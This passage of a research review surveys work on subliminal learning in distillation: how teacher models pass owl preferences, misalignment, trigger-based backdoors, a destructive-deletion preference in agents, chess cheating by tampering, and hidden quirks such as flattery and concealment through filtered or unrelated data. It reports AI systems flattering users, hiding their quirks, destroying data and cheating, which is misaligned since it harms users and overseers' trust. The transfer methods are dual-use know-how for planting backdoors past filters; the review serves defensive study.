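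On-policy training on dangerous requests can correct the student at the points where it decides whether to comply. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) found that this training reduced both harmful responses and unnecessary refusals, and preserved reasoning better than comparable off-policy training. This is encouraging because the tool-call student improved in one direction but got worse in the other. The training still depends on the developer including the right requests.

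## Do a teacher's traits reach the student through data that never shows them?

Training on dangerous requests corrects a student directly because the data contain the relevant behaviour. But a student can also pick up a trait from text unrelated to it. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) named this effect, and Nature published a later version of the work in April 2026. The effect matters for truncated distillation because it shows that training can change outputs the loss doesn't measure. It also raises the possibility that the teacher's improbable tokens carry traits, in which case truncation might block them.

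### Numbers from a model that loves owls

The basic experiment uses two copies of one model, a teacher and a student. Cloud and colleagues gave the teacher a system prompt (a standing instruction that precedes the conversation) telling it to love owls, and asked it to continue sequences of numbers. They kept only replies in a strict format of numbers and separators. They then fine-tuned the student on these replies, without the system prompt, and asked it about its favourite animal in many wordings. It named owls much more often than before. Zur, Loftus and colleagues (2025), in *It's Owl in the Numbers*, report a success rate of 60% for GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model.

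Cloud and colleagues compared the student with the original model and with a student fine-tuned on numbers from a teacher that had no system prompt. The second comparison rules out the possibility that training on numbers from any teacher increases a model's preference for owls. The effect also appeared for other animals and for trees, and when the teacher wrote code or step-by-step reasoning instead of numbers.

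Harmful traits spread in the same way. One teacher was fine-tuned on insecure code and became *misaligned*, meaning here that it gave harmful answers to ordinary questions. A student trained on this teacher's numbers became misaligned too, even when the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. In a more realistic version, the teacher wrote out its reasoning on maths problems, and the researchers kept only correct answers with harmless reasoning. The student still became misaligned, while students of aligned teachers did not.

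Cloud and colleagues looked for hints of the trait that the filters might have missed. They read many examples themselves and asked language models to find the trait in the data, but neither method reliably detected it. Better evidence against such hints comes from changing the student. Numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher transmitted the preference to GPT-4.1 nano but not to Qwen2.5. If the numbers had contained a meaning related to owls, Qwen2.5 should have learned it too. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did transmit preferences to each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint. The Nature version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026), states the condition a little more loosely, requiring base models that are the same or "behaviourally matched".

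The owl teacher was instructed to show its trait, and the misaligned teacher acquired its trait through training. So these experiments are weak evidence about a trait that a teacher shows once in 10,000 responses.

### Why the starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues prove a theorem that explains part of this. If teacher and student start from the same weights, one small enough gradient step on the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher, whatever the training inputs are.

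The core of the argument is short. Let $\Delta_T$ be the change that turned the shared starting weights into the teacher, and let $J$ describe how the outputs used in distillation respond to each weight. At the start, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about $J\Delta_T$. If the student minimises the squared difference with a step of size $\eta$, its own change is

$$\Delta_S = \eta\, J^\top J\,\Delta_T, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta_T^\top \Delta_S = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta_T\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

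The student's step can't point away from the teacher, and it points towards the teacher whenever the two models' outputs on the training data differ. If the teacher's change came from a small gradient step on some loss, the student's step lowers that loss too, even if the loss concerns owls and the student's inputs are all numbers. Using KL instead of squared error puts a covariance matrix between $J^\top$ and $J$, but the product is still positive semidefinite. This also holds for a renormalised top-k loss on a fixed head, where $J$ covers only the head tokens.

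A model with two weights, $a$ and $b$, shows why the shared start is essential. Suppose the trait is the output $a$, and the distillation data contain only the output $a+b$. The teacher starts with both weights at 0, and its training raises $a$ to 1, so its $a+b$ is also 1. If the student also starts with both weights at 0, gradient descent raises each to 0.5 to match the teacher's $a+b$, and the student gains half the trait without training on it. If the student instead starts at $a=0$ and $b=2$, its $a+b$ is too high, so training lowers each weight by 0.5. The trait ends at −0.5, further from the teacher's value of 1 than where it started.

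The theorem covers only one small training step, while real training takes thousands. It also concerns the teacher's training loss as a whole, so the student's probability of giving a particular rare response can still move away from the teacher's.

### A network that learns digits from noise

The clearest demonstration uses a small image classifier. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, repeated an experiment by Cloud and colleagues 100 times and measured what happened at each training step. The network has ten outputs for the digits and three that have no assigned meaning. The teacher learns to classify 50,000 images of handwritten digits, with a loss on the ten digit outputs only. The student starts from the teacher's initial weights but trains on 60,000 images of random noise. Its loss is the KL divergence between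 the two models' softmax over the three extra outputs.

The student therefore never sees a digit or gets a target for any digit output. It still classified 55% of test digits correctly on average, where guessing would give 10%. Individual runs ranged from 26% to 76%.

This is a small-scale case of truncated distillation. The softmax over three of the thirteen logits corresponds to a renormalised head of three tokens, and the ten digit outputs are the tail. The loss has zero gradient on every digit logit, so the weights connecting the last hidden layer to the digit outputs keep their random starting values. Training does change the two hidden layers, which feed all thirteen outputs. The teacher's training likewise left the weights behind the three meaningless outputs unchanged, so both models compute those outputs from their hidden layers in the same way. Matching those outputs therefore pulls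 the student's hidden layers towards the teacher's, which improves the digit outputs.

This is compatible with the earlier result that a renormalised loss leaves the tail unconstrained. The loss won't correct an unconstrained output that goes wrong, but the output can still move when training changes weights it shares with other outputs. The starting weights influence where it moves, and if the teacher and student share them, the side effects of training tend to bring the student closer to the teacher. Khanbayov and Kurban used teachers and students of different sizes, so the theorem doesn't guarantee this for their models, and in their truncated runs the student's tail mass drifted further from the teacher's.

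Kitkana and Arora compared the distillation gradient at each step with the gradient that would directly improve digit classification. Their average cosine similarity was only 0.0075, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle. But the similarity was positive on 78% of steps, and the small gains added up.

To test whether this alignment caused the learning, they removed it. Whenever the distillation gradient $g$ had a positive component along the digit gradient $g_{\text{trait}}$, they subtracted that component:

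$$\tilde g = g - \frac{g^\top g_{\text{trait}}}{\lVert g_{\text{trait}}\rVert^2}\, g_{\text{trait}}$$

Accuracy on digits fell to 10.1%, which is chance, but the student matched the three meaningless outputs as well as before. The two distillation loss curves looked identical, so a developer who watched only that loss could not have told which student had learned the digits.

This subtraction works as a defence only for a trait the developer already knows how to measure, because it requires the trait's gradient. *Liminal training*, a method from an earlier study, works without a measure of the trait. Early in training, it penalises the student for departing from its original outputs, then it relaxes the penalty. Kitkana and Arora found that it slowed the learning but still left accuracy at 49%.

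### Does removing improbable tokens stop the transfer?

Zur and colleagues proposed that the trait travels through *entangled tokens*. A model's logits can't all move independently, so raising the probability of one token also raises the probability of some others. In Qwen2.5-7B, "owl" is entangled with "087". A teacher that loves owls would therefore write "087" slightly more often, and a student that learns to write "087" would become slightly more likely to say "owl". *Subliminal Learning as a Byproduct of Superposition* (2025) proposed a similar mechanism for features inside the model, and found in toy models that preventing features from sharing dimensions suppressed subliminal learning.

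Zur and colleagues found evidence for entanglement. Telling Qwen2.5-7B that it loves the number 23 raised its preference for cats from 1% to 90% without any training. Similar prompts worked for 12 of 18 animals, while subliminal learning worked for 7. For most animals, the entangled numbers were also more common in that animal's training data than in the data for other animals.

Entangled numbers usually have low probability, so Zur and colleagues tried to block them by generating the data only from more likely tokens. When the owl teacher could write only tokens with a probability above 5%, the success rate for GPT-4.1 nano fell from 60% to about 28%. This cutoff is severe because at most 19 tokens can exceed 5% at any position. Improbable tokens contributed to the success rate, but almost half of it remained without them. The test covers one animal and one model.

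Later work suggests why so much survived. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) report in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that Schrodi and colleagues found subliminal learning even when the student trained only on tokens that are not entangled. Schrodi and colleagues instead traced the signal to *divergence tokens*, the few positions where teachers with different traits would predict different next numbers. Leaving those tokens out of the loss eliminated the effect. Entanglement also doesn't explain why a student that has learned to love cats never names cats when Blank and colleagues ask for its least favourite animal. If training simply boosted the word "cat", that answer should become more likely too.

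A divergence token can be the teacher's most probable token, in which case truncation cannot remove it. Suppose an ordinary model gives the number 412 a probability of 51% and 533 a probability of 49%, and the cat prompt reverses these figures. Under greedy decoding, which truncates to the single most probable token, the ordinary model always writes 412 and the cat teacher always writes 533, so a difference of two percentage points becomes a complete difference in output. If the prompt instead raises some number's probability from 1% to 3%, greedy data do not show the change.

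Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect of the teacher's sampling temperature depended on the trait. A preference for cats transferred best from greedy data, while a preference for eagles transferred better at higher temperatures. They suggest that the cat teacher is confident at its divergence tokens and the eagle teacher spreads its probability over several numbers, but they did not test this directly. The result for cats shows that truncating the teacher's samples can strengthen the transfer, so it is not a dependable defence.

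Leaving tokens out of training can also give a model a preference that no teacher has. Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, trained models on uniformly random numbers from 0 to 999. They estimated how much each number would push the model towards naming a certain animal, and used these estimates to choose which numbers to leave out of the loss. This changed which animals the models named as their favourites. The numbers that worked best differed between models, and even between random seeds for the same model. Because Long and Paulo chose the numbers deliberately, an ordinary cutoff is much less likely to have such an effect, but a developer can't assume that dropping tokens leaves a model's preferences unchanged.

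### Memorised facts in soft labels

A teacher's full output can also reveal facts that the training examples leave out. In *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, Behrens and Zdeborová (2025) studied what students learn from *soft labels*, which give the teacher's probability for every possible answer. They trained teachers to memorise random pairings of inputs and classes, so that no pattern linked one pair to another. They then trained students on soft labels for some of the pairs and tested them on the rest.

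In one experiment, the teacher was GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, fine-tuned to memorise 6,000 sequences of three numbers, each randomly assigned one of 1,000 classes. A student trained on the teacher's soft labels for 20% of the sequences classified 21% of the remaining ones correctly. With soft labels for 80%, the student classified 65% of the rest correctly. Guessing would give 0.1% in both cases.

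In the simplest case, the teacher is a linear classifier with 1,600 weights that has memorised about 2,016 examples. A student that sees the teacher's logits for 80% of them has about 1,613 linear equations, enough to solve for all 1,600 weights. The student then has the entire teacher, including its answers for the roughly 400 examples the student never saw. Behrens and Zdeborová measured at least 99% accuracy on those examples. The same counting argument applies to recovering a teacher's tail from a large enough head, and here the solution doesn't depend on any starting weights.

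Behrens and Zdeborová also tested how much the small entries matter, using a network with 100 classes. Setting the smallest 1, 10 or 50 entries of each soft label to zero reduced accuracy on the unseen examples. Removing even one entry reduced it severely in cases where the student would otherwise have recovered the teacher fully. In another test, they deleted every training example of one class but kept its entries in the labels of other examples, and the student still recognised the class well. When they kept the examples and deleted those entries, accuracy on the class collapsed. They suggest that the common practice of keeping only the top k values may prevent memorised facts from transferring.

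This is a reasonable guess, but the experiment differs from top-k distillation in ways that probably exaggerate the damage. It used labels computed at a temperature of 20, where two classes whose logits differ by 10 have probabilities in a ratio of only 1.65 to 1, compared with about 22,000 to 1 at temperature 1. Zeroing an entry also trains the student to give that class no probability, which is a false target. A renormalised loss would leave the class out.

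Soft labels can also transmit a teacher's failure to learn a rule. Behrens and Zdeborová trained small transformers on addition with a fixed modulus, using teachers that had memorised their examples without learning the rule. At temperature 10, students recovered the teacher's memorised answers to examples held out from their own training, but they did not learn the rule, despite training five times as long as the teacher. At temperature 0.1, where the labels contain little besides the top answer, students with enough data learned the rule and outperformed the teacher.

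### A direction inside the model

Divergence tokens show where the signal is in the data, but not how a student trained on numbers acquires a preference for cats. Blank and colleagues argue that the student learns a *steering vector*, a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal state to shift its behaviour, for instance towards talking about cats. On this account, a prompt that induces a trait acts much like such a vector. Adding the vector changes every kind of text the model writes, including number sequences, and the student reproduces those changes by learning a similar vector.

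Blank and colleagues computed the teacher's vector by averaging the difference between its internal states with the cat prompt and with a neutral one. During fine-tuning, the student's internal state shifted in a closely aligned direction. Removing the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, with the cat prompt still in place, eliminated nearly all of the transfer. When they added the vector to a model without the prompt, the numbers it produced transmitted the preference. In the finished student, undoing the change along the learned direction removed more than half of the acquired behaviour, and they acknowledge that a sizeable part remains unexplained.

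The account helps predict which traits will transfer. Across 16 animals in Qwen2.5-7B, the strength of direct steering correlated with the strength of subliminal learning at 0.75. Steering could not induce a preference for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs, and none of these preferences transferred. Peacocks seemed to be an exception because steering worked, but the student did not acquire the preference after two passes through the data. The student did acquire it after ten passes.

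The steering account also explains why the teacher and student models must match. A vector for cats has meaningful effects, such as more talk of cats, and arbitrary ones that depend on how the particular model represents things. Filtering out everything except numbers leaves only the arbitrary effects, which help another copy of the same model recover the vector but are of little use to a different model.

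In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) also transmitted traits from steered teachers. They found that the training gradients on such data correlate with the teacher's steering vector, which developers could use to audit data that looks harmless. Adding random noise to the weights of both teacher and student made the transfer 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama. This is consistent with the signal depending on arbitrary features of the weights rather than on meaning.

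If the steering account is right, only some rare behaviours can spread through unrelated data. A general tendency to give harmful advice may well correspond to a direction in the model's internal state, and a small shift along it would affect many kinds of text. A dangerous response that depends on one improbable token at one position may have no such direction, so it may leave no trace in unrelated data.

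The account doesn't cover every case of subliminal learning. Blank and colleagues found that in language models it required an adaptive optimiser such as Adam, which scales each weight's updates separately. Plain gradient descent reached a similarly low training loss without transmitting the trait. Blank and colleagues mention other researchers who transmitted the trait with plain gradient descent after tuning, but they could not reproduce that result. In small classifiers, however, Cloud and colleagues found the effect with any optimiser, even after a single plain gradient step.

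### Is subliminal learning an artefact of LoRA?

Most of these experiments fine-tune the student with LoRA, which trains only added weights. The *rank* of the addition sets its size. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, a rank-8 addition has 65,536 trainable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the matrix itself.

Nief and colleagues argue that subliminal learning depends on this method. They trained students on 10,000 examples at different ranks. Transfer was usually strongest at middle ranks, but it was weak at very low and very high ranks and absent when they trained all the weights. The system prompt mattered just as much. The table shows how often Qwen2.5-7B named wolves after training on a wolf teacher's numbers, compared with 8.9% before training.

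| System prompt in training, then in testing | Rank 2 | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default, same | 1.0% | 20.8% | 50.4% | 22.0% |
| Qwen's default, none | 11.4% | 12.9% | 12.9% | 10.7% |
| A ChatGPT prompt, same | 61.0% | 97.9% | 95.7% | 17.9% |

A student trained with Qwen's default prompt, which tells the model that it is Qwen, lost most of the preference when the researchers removed that prompt. They traced the effect to the word "Qwen". Switching on the LoRA weights only at that word restored most of the preference, and switching them on everywhere else produced very little. The acquired trait is therefore partly conditional, and a tester who uses a different system prompt may miss it. *Measuring subliminal trait transfer with confusion matrices* (2026) also calls the effect "very brittle" and adds that nobody can yet reliably predict which traits a training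 process will transmit.

Feng (2026), in *Subliminal learning happens at every rank*, disputes the claim about LoRA. Nief and colleagues used one learning rate for every rank, although low ranks need larger learning rates under their setup. When Feng tuned the rate separately for each rank, still with 10,000 examples, low-rank students acquired the trait. Students trained at rank 256 or with full fine-tuning stayed at the baseline whatever the rate.

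More data then closed most of the remaining gap. With 250,000 examples, every LoRA rank from 2 to 256 acquired the trait, and full fine-tuning came close as its dataset grew to a million. The new examples had to be distinct. Two passes through 25,800 examples transmitted more of the trait than forty passes through 10,000.

Blank and colleagues had also trained on 10,000 examples and found no transfer under full fine-tuning. Feng points out that every request in the data they released used the same random seed. This cut the variety of the first number in each reply from about 780 equally likely values to about 100. The flaw may have made transfer harder to detect, though low-rank students learned from the same data.

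Feng's results are strong evidence that subliminal learning doesn't require LoRA. They don't undermine the finding about system prompts, because Feng varied the rank, the learning rate and the data but not the prompt. Low ranks also don't always produce more transfer. Transfer grew with rank when Feng's students learned from ordinary pairs of preferred and rejected answers, selected because the trait prompt affected the teacher's preference between them.

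One of Feng's runs also shows how truncation at test time can hide a trait. Over the first thousand steps of full fine-tuning on 500,000 examples, the student almost never named cats in its sampled answers, and then the rate rose sharply. The probability it gave to "cat" had been rising smoothly from the start, but Feng sampled the answers with a top-p of 0.8 and a top-k of 20, so "cat" could not appear until its probability passed the cutoff.

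### Why sampled text needs so much data

In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) also found that larger sets of independent examples strengthen the transfer and often turn a vague preference into the teacher's specific one. This may be because small datasets contain too little information about the trait, or because the randomness of sampling obscures the information they do contain.

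Chen, Ding and colleagues separated these explanations in *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (October 2026). They froze a model's weights, gave the teacher a known steering vector and trained the student to recover it from number sequences. One version of the student learned from the teacher's sampled tokens, and the other from the teacher's full next-token distributions on the same text. The student recovered the vector almost perfectly from a few hundred sequences when it had the full distributions, but fell well short with sampled tokens, even with tens of thousands of sequences. A few hundred sequences therefore contain enough information, and most of the extra data averages out noise.

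The noise does its damage late in training. At the first step, the two versions have almost the same gradient, and it points in a poor direction, because it favours whichever parts of the vector affect the numbers most. Further steps gradually recover the other parts. Take one direction in which the vector has size $\delta$, and let $\lambda$ measure how strongly that direction affects the number predictions. After $k$ steps of size $\eta$ on $N$ sampled tokens, the expected squared error is approximately

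$$\underbrace{(1-\eta\lambda)^{2k}\,\delta^2}_{\text{not yet learned}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{\big(1-(1-\eta\lambda)^k\big)^2}{N\lambda}}_{\text{sampling noise}}$$

The first term shrinks as training continues, while the second grows towards $1/(N\lambda)$. A direction that hardly affects the numbers has a small $\lambda$, so the student learns it slowly and ends up with a lot of noise in it. Training on full distributions removes the second term, so more training keeps helping.

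The experiments matched this pattern. With 500 sequences, the student learning from sampled tokens had its lowest error after 100 updates and then got steadily worse. With 8,000 sequences, its error was lowest after 880 updates. Sampling new replies to the same 500 prompts helped as much as adding new prompts, which again suggests that the student needed less noise, not more varied prompts. This explanation also fits Feng's finding about repeated passes, since repeating a dataset repeats its sampling errors.

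Chen and colleagues note that their student learned only a single vector, so the explanation may not carry over to LoRA or full fine-tuning. If it does, the full-vocabulary targets that best correct the tail of a student's distribution are also the most efficient way to give it a hidden trait, at least when teacher and student share a base model. They did not test top-k targets. Renormalised top-k targets still give the exact ratios between the tokens they keep, without sampling noise, so they may well transmit such a trait with far less data than training on text would need.

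## Does behaviour that appears only under rare conditions reach the student?

A preference for owls can affect almost everything a model writes, including its number sequences, so a student can pick it up from nearly any of the teacher's text. But the student never sees a conditional behaviour if no training prompt meets its condition. The student can still acquire the behaviour, though in experiments so far this has happened much more readily through the teacher's probabilities than through its sampled text.

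The probabilities are informative because training in a conditional behaviour changes weights that the model also uses on ordinary prompts. Suppose a teacher refuses when three particular words occur together, and any one of them alone raises the chance that its answer opens with "Sorry" from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000. If we sample 3,000 answers to prompts with one such word, there is a 41% chance that none opens with "Sorry", compared with 74% for a normal teacher, so the text is weak evidence of which teacher wrote it. The logits show the threefold increase at the start of every answer, provided that the head includes "Sorry".

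Learning this small shift on ordinary prompts will produce refusals on triggered ones only if the two kinds of prompt rely on the same weights. The argument behind the shared-initialisation theorem makes this more precise. After one small step on ordinary prompts $x$, with squared error as the loss, the student's logits on a triggered prompt $x^*$ change by

$$\Delta z(x^*) = \eta\, J(x^*)\sum_x J(x)^\top J(x)\,\Delta_T$$

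As before, $\Delta_T$ is the weight change that produced the teacher, and $J(x)$ describes how the outputs on a prompt $x$ respond to each weight. The product $J(x^*)J(x)^\top$ measures how much a weight change from training on $x$ alters the output on the trigger prompt $x^*$. If it is zero for every training prompt, the step teaches the student nothing about the trigger. The product is likely to be larger for a training prompt that contains part of the trigger than for one that contains none of it.

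### Rare triggers and common ones

Experiments with backdoors support this. In *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) distilled six backdoored versions of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, into a clean 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 student. They matched logits on Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions. With the trigger present, the teachers gave harmful answers to 10% to 93% of harmful requests, and the students to at most 5.7%. For half the backdoors, the trigger made no difference to the student's rate or slightly lowered it. At most about 1% of the Alpaca instructions contained parts of these triggers.

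They then built each trigger from several words that are individually common in the training data but seldom occur together. These backdoors transferred much better. In one test, the teacher answered in French whenever the trigger was present. Three students did the same for 50% to 69% of prompts with the trigger and only 2% to 3% of prompts without it. The highest rate came from a Llama 2 teacher and a Mistral student, so transfer didn't require a shared base model.

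To find out where the signal came from, De Muri and colleagues removed every Alpaca instruction that contained a trigger word, then gradually put them back. Transfer grew as they did so, and most of it came from instructions that contained exactly one of the words, so the student had learned from examples that met only part of the condition.

The behaviour can also transfer without its condition. A Qwen2.5 teacher with a backdoor for harmful answers complied with 98.4% of harmful requests with the trigger and 4.3% without it. Its student complied with 63.3% with the trigger and 45.3% without it. Some of the student's compliance without the trigger may come from the loss of refusals during distillation, which happens with clean teachers too. But a developer who expected the backdoor to stay hidden or disappear would have ended up with a student that was unsafe on prompts without the trigger.

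### The same answers, as text and as logits

*Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026) compared sequence and logit distillation directly by giving students the same training text and changing only the target. The teachers were Qwen3-1.7B and a Gemma 4 model, here called Gemma-4B. Each taught a copy of its original model and a smaller related model.

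The backdoor made the teachers refuse requests that contained a trigger. To create it, the researchers fine-tuned each teacher on about 1,000 instructions, half of which contained a trigger and had the same one-sentence refusal as the answer. They tried four triggers: a made-up word, two random five-digit numbers and a set of three common words of the kind De Muri and colleagues used. The teachers then refused at least 98.5% of requests with a trigger and at most 5.5% of those without one.

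For distillation, each teacher answered 3,000 questions from Dolly, a public instruction dataset, and separately wrote 3,000 number sequences. None of the training examples demonstrated the backdoor. The table shows the share of triggered requests that the students refused. The first four rows are for the common-word trigger.

| Student | Before | Numbers, text | Numbers, logits | Dolly, text | Dolly, logits |
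|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.0% | 0.5% | 9.0% | 3.0% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 6.5% | 0.0% | 19.0% |
| Gemma-4B | 1.5% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.5% | 85.5% |
| Gemma-2B | 1.5% | 2.0% | 2.5% | 0.0% | 56.5% |
| Average, all four triggers | 2.2% | 2.1% | 9.9% | 1.3% | 31.0% |

Training on sampled text didn't change the students' backdoor behaviour, while training on logits for the same text transferred much of the backdoor. The Dolly logits also transferred the other three triggers, at rates from 6.5% to 46.0%, although those triggers contain no common words. Having parts of the trigger in the data therefore helps but isn't essential. The number-sequence results fit the overlap argument less well. For Gemma-4B, number logits transferred one of the five-digit triggers at 35.0% and the common-word trigger at only 2.0%, as expected if familiar digits help. Qwen3-1.7B showed no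 clear pattern of this kind.

Mansurov and colleagues kept only the teacher's top 1,000 tokens at each position, although they at times describe the logit students as seeing its full distribution. Those tokens are less than 1% of Qwen3's vocabulary and too few to determine the rest of the distribution at that position, which would take 2,049 tokens for Qwen3-1.7B. Truncated distillation therefore transmitted the backdoor without the teacher's tail. But 1,000 tokens is far more than most recent recipes keep, and very probably includes the usual openings of a refusal, which the top ten could omit.

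The students did not copy the backdoor exactly. They refused in their own words, never repeating the teacher's refusal sentence verbatim, and some gave the trigger as the reason, for instance by objecting that the made-up word was not valid in a database query. They may therefore have learned a broader rule, such as refusing requests that contain something out of place. Testing them with other odd insertions would settle this, but the researchers tried only the four triggers.

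Their conclusion that sampled text does not transmit the backdoor at all is probably too strong. The refusal rates come from greedy decoding, which produces a refusal only once it is the most probable answer, so a smaller shift would not appear in the table. On triggered prompts, the Gemma-4B student assigned the tokens of the refusal sentence an average probability of about 4% before distillation, 25% after training on Dolly text and 56% after training on Dolly logits. Without a student distilled from a clean teacher for comparison, we can't tell how much of the rise to 25% came from the backdoor.

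Most of these results also come from a single training run each. The gap between text and logits is large and appears in all four students, so it is unlikely to be chance, but the differences between individual triggers could be.

### A backdoor that passed through 29 tokens

A backdoor can also pass through a much smaller head, and through data unrelated to the trigger or the behaviour. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen3.5-9B teacher to answer in French when the prompt gave a female name and in English otherwise. The teacher answered in French for 95.5% of prompts with female names and for none of the others. It then wrote number sequences with no names or French in them.

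The student started from the same model and trained on about 90,000 of these sequences. At each position, the researchers took the teacher's top 32 tokens, kept only those among the 29 tokens that occur in valid number sequences, and renormalised both models over them. This very strict truncation left all French words in the tail, where the loss has zero gradient on their logits. The student still answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with the female names from the teacher's training, 20.2% with new female names, and none with male names or no name. Unlike the Qwen2.5 student above, it learned the condition as well as the behaviour.

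The setup favoured transfer. The researchers kept the half of the sequences most characteristic of the teacher and restricted LoRA to the attention layers in both models. Even so, the rate of French answers varied widely across the three students, at 15.0%, 16.8% and 38.8%. When the researchers applied LoRA of the same rank to all layers, the rate never exceeded 1.0%. These results show that a truncated objective can transmit a backdoor through unrelated data, but not that ordinary distillation usually will.

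Sampled text also worked, but it took far more data. A student trained on 4.5 million number sequences first answered in French after about 3.4 million examples. Its rate of French answers peaked at 17.0% and ended at 8.5%. Its teacher and LoRA settings were different, so we can't tell exactly how much more data sampled text requires. Still, Mansurov and colleagues used only 3,000 sequences, less than a thousandth of the number this student needed, which may be enough to explain why they saw no effect.

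The teacher's backdoor in the text experiment came from a single steering vector. The researchers added the same vector at the end of every prompt, but the model's later layers produced French only when the prompt contained a female name. A fixed shift in the model's internal state can therefore cause conditional behaviour, so the steering account of subliminal learning can cover such behaviour as well as general preferences.

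A behaviour can be rare in ordinary use even though its cause is always present. Dubiński and colleagues used a steering vector to make a 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 model cheat at chess by tampering with the game, then trained students on its number sequences using truncated logits. The students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model and at most 7.3% for students of control teachers. Few ordinary prompts involve a chess game, but the steering vector was active while the teacher generated every number.

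The student needed the logits to learn a skill it lacked entirely. The same researchers trained a teacher to predict the outputs of a small, randomly generated neural network. The predictions of a student trained on top-32 logits for unrelated text explained 38% of the variation in those outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher. A student trained on the sampled text learned the right answer format, but its predictions explained none of the variation. For two other random networks, the logit students' predictions explained only 21% and 25%, slightly less than a simple linear fit. But sampled text was enough to strengthen a skill the student already had. After training on 11,000 ordinary answers from a teacher that was good at counting letters, the student's accuracy at that task rose from 27.3% to 59.8%.

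### An agent that prefers to delete

Sampled text can transfer a behaviour with very little data if the behaviour is general enough. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) gave a teacher agent based on Llama-3.1-8B a preference for deleting things by fine-tuning it on 150 tasks for which deletion was the right response. They then had it write 400 plans for safe tasks, such as reading files and producing reports, and discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or matched a list of words such as "remove", "wipe" and "clean". The student, a fresh copy of the same model, trained only on the remaining plans.

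The test had 100 ambiguous tasks. In one, the student had to deal with an account that had broken the terms of service, and could delete it, suspend it or flag it for review. Across three training runs, the student chose a destructive action first in an average of 35.5% of trials, compared with 1.2% for the original model. The rates for the individual runs were 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8%, so the average is a poor guide to any single student.

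Part of the increase came from the form of the teacher's plans and was unrelated to deletion. The plans were short and usually named one tool, which taught the student to act at once instead of looking into the problem. Dang and colleagues measured this with a control teacher, trained on the same 150 tasks but with every destructive tool replaced by a reversible one. Its student chose a destructive action first in 6.9% of trials, compared with 16.4% for a student of a teacher trained on random harmless tasks.

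A more realistic test let the agents investigate before acting and carried out their commands in a simulated environment.

| Model | First scored action destructive | Episodes ending with something destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| Student of the reversible-tool teacher | 4.9% | 11.2% |
| Student of the deletion teacher | 24.9% | 33.9% |

The 20-point gap in the first column is the best estimate of how much the teacher's preference itself contributed. The student still mostly followed explicit instructions not to delete and did about as well as the original model on general benchmarks, so it had not simply become reckless.

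Better cleaning didn't help. A second language model checked the retained plans and removed only one, and students trained on the rest averaged 41.8%. Removing that plan changed one student's rate from 8.8% to 27.8%, so these runs are unstable. The filter may even have added to the signal, because removing 39% to 84% of the deletion teacher's plans changed which tasks the student saw. Students tended to be more destructive when the filter had removed more plans, but this could be because it removed more plans from teachers with a stronger preference. At 14 and 32 billion parameters, the filter removed much less and the preference still transferred.

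Those removal rates also show that the preference was not rare. The teacher mentioned deletion or something similar in a large share of plans for tasks that didn't call for it, so the preference probably affected the remaining plans too.

The researchers also tested a conditional version, with teachers trained to destroy things only when the prompt contained a trigger phrase. None of the three students acquired the policy; their rates of destructive action changed by −0.6, +0.2 and −1.0 percentage points. But the teachers had learned it poorly, acting destructively in only 18.4%, 34.8% and 64.4% of triggered trials, and each student was trained on at most 400 short texts. The result is therefore almost no evidence about whether a well-learned trigger would transfer.

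### Fourteen implanted quirks

*Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (Prasanna, Tay and Westover, 2026) tested a wider range of behaviours. The teachers were 14 versions of Llama-3.3-70B from AuditBench, a public collection of models with implanted quirks. Some quirks are general, such as flattering every user. Others are conditional, such as giving only positive feedback to researchers at one company, or inventing citations when asked for sources on AI safety. The teachers had learned about their quirks from synthetic documents and were then trained not to admit them.

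The student was the original Llama-3.3-70B, trained on the teachers' answers to Alpaca instructions. The loss was forward KL with the tail token described earlier and a head of 20 tokens.

The researchers then asked teachers and students about themselves, using three system prompts that encouraged openness to different degrees. On average, the teachers admitted their quirk in 4%, 7% and 22% of answers, and the students in 16%, 40% and 65%. The student figures are the highest from any checkpoint, which inflates them somewhat. But when scored the same way, a student of a teacher with no quirk reached at most 1.5% for 12 of the 14 quirks, so distillation alone did not produce most of the admissions.

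Explicit demonstrations in the data explain little of this. One quirk makes the model peppier as a conversation goes on, which single-turn answers can't show. Students of that teacher still described the quirk in over 80% of their answers under the most direct system prompt, compared with 22.5% for the teacher. Prasanna and colleagues found no significant change in the admission rate when they removed every training example that visibly showed a quirk. They used sampled text for this comparison because logits could have revealed the quirk even where the text did not. Logits gave higher admission rates than text overall, especially for the quirks that appeared least often in the training data.

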